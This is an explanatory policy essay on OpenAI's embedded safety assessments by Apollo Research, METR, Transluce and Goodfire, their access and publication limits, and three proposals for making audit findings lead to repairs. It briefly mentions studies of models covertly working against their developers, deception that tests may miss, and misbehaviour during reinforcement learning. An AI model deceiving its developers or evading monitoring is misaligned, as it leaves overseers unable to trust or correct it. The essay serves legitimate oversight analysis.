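The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board already has some power to act on findings. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that at other times its requests for more data also caused delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes him in a critical review of the company's oversight. The campaign finds it encouraging that the committee has used its powers, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why it did.

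On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* under which staff from four organisations will work inside the company. The committee will receive some findings directly. The table draws on the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
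| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some results published |

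The assessors will have much more time than the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack. Those three researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and gave so much of the analysis to AI agents that their work suffered.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no other payment. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

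Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public could not use, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so the restriction affects public pressure more than the committee's knowledge.

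None of the terms Transluce lists requires OpenAI to act on a finding. Transluce can take disputes over access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. If Transluce finds that a test for deception misses most deception, the committee will know, but OpenAI has no deadline for improving the test.

Goodfire's agreement may lead to repairs more directly. The main readers of Goodfire's findings are the researchers who train the models, and OpenAI says they will use the findings to make safety improvements. Working this closely with OpenAI also makes Goodfire look less like an independent check. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

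The seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Whether this speeds up repairs depends on how the period ends. OpenAI has a deadline if the assessor can publish after, say, 60 days whether or not the problem is fixed. If publication must wait for the repair, a slow repair also delays public disclosure of the problem.

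### Do the assessors have enough access?

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors can't read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four organisations appear to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that assessors learn what they have missed by talking to employees.

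Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a finding would therefore struggle to tell Apollo in confidence. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, but those reports go to the company.

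Apollo also faces limits on what it can publish from its conversations. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The narrow scope of the work is a separate problem. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed assessment is less expansive. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could complete any of the projects without learning how many earlier findings were still open.

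Former OpenAI staff have also criticised the agreements. Mikita Balesni said he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment. According to Mowshowitz, Balesni is one of three safety researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make current employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

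OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The point about standards is fair. The AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, but it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the agreements offer less than Altman promised.

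The assessors describe the agreements more modestly than Altman did. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the project a first step. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In June, by contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

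The right to describe an assessment's limits helps keep readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a thorough one, but it is much less useful for remediation. A reader who learns that OpenAI withheld some evidence about a flaw still doesn't know whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second assessment in early 2027 that may come closer to answering that question. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results inform decisions to release models, but they have not settled the details.

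OpenAI said in its announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement does not mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI is replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one. The accord is voluntary, so in either case OpenAI could narrow the programme without breaking a law.

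### Three proposals, from report to retest

Researchers have proposed several ways to make findings harder to ignore. The table shows how three of them would help at each of the six stages a finding has to go through.

| Stage | Assurance levels | Internal audit | Comprehension audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Deeper access reveals problems that product tests miss | Auditors can examine confidential records throughout the year | Auditors record each gap in staff's understanding |
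| Notice | Board and executives get the full report | Head of audit reports directly to the board | Contributors, managers and company leaders get the report |
| Interpret | The level tells readers how much confidence to have | Auditors can connect a model's flaw to a weak control | Staff can correct the draft and appeal |
| Rank | No direct effect from the level itself | The board approves what to audit, but managers may still rank the repairs | A failure pauses every release that depends on the work |
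| Fix | Auditors make recommendations | Managers remain responsible | A named person has a deadline |
| Retest | Conclusions lapse when their assumptions no longer hold | A later audit can check the repair | Restrictions stay until auditors verify the repair |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

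The levels would help most with interpreting findings. If managers doubted the evaluator's report on the safeguard, an auditor with AAL-2 access could check which version of the model the evaluator had tested, read the safeguard's code and interview the engineers. But the level measures the quality of the evidence, so a company could have a flaw audited at the highest feasible level and never repair it.

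Brundage and colleagues also want audits to be backed by institutions that would give companies a stronger reason to act on the findings. Government buyers could require an audit, and a non-profit body could oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation. They want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, as the payment method in the Gujarat experiment did.

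**Internal audit.** Gomez and colleagues describe an audit department that could examine a developer's models, systems and governance. Model audits would test dangerous abilities and safeguards. System audits would cover monitoring, access to unreleased models and incident response. Governance audits would cover who can approve a release, who can overrule a warning, and how a warning reaches the board. Governance audits bear most directly on how a developer handles findings, and they are also the cheapest.

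The main advantage is at the noticing stage. The head of audit could take the evaluator's report directly to the board, whereas product managers might withhold it until after the launch. Annual audits could be too infrequent, since about three major releases would pass between them. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different layers at different intervals, and consider quick reviews and continuous auditing as well as annual cycles.

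Having employees do the audits puts the company's secrets at less risk, but outside auditors raise fewer doubts about independence. One compromise is to employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. To check whether repairs last, a board could ask this executive to retest a sample of findings six months after they are closed. That would be a better check than counting closed findings, which can reward paperwork rather than repairs.

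**Comprehension audits.** Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They worry that staff approve work that nobody understands. An auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

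The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a conditional pass, the responsible manager gets a deadline for correcting the problem. After a failure, an executive becomes responsible, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in place during the appeal. The board would normally rely on the original meeting, so that staff don't gain time to study. If a team misses the meeting, its work goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

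This is the only one of the three proposals with explicit consequences for repeat failures. A team with repeat failures could lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. If failures are widespread, the company must change its safety framework to address their causes. The rules would therefore take related failures into account even if no manager remembered the earlier cases.

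The number of audits matters because auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction *f* of all pieces of work would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits per quarter give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5 percent, the same 17 audits give only a 58 percent chance, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent. If they cluster in one overworked team, choosing work from every team would be safer than sampling purely at random.

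Comprehension audits would do more than the other two proposals to move a finding through its last three stages, but they deal with only one kind of finding, gaps in engineers' understanding. Engineers might pass by explaining why they built the safeguard to read only the opening pages of a document, and the hacking requests would still get through. A developer could apply the same procedure to an evaluator's finding by giving it an owner and a deadline and blocking the release until someone outside the team had retested the repair.

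The proposal also depends on a company's engineering and research leaders to enforce a pause, even though they are often under pressure to launch. Auditors would monitor whether the company complied. Bodkin and colleagues want each developer to write the consequences into its safety framework in advance. California's SB 53 would then require large developers to apply those consequences for as long as they remained in the framework.
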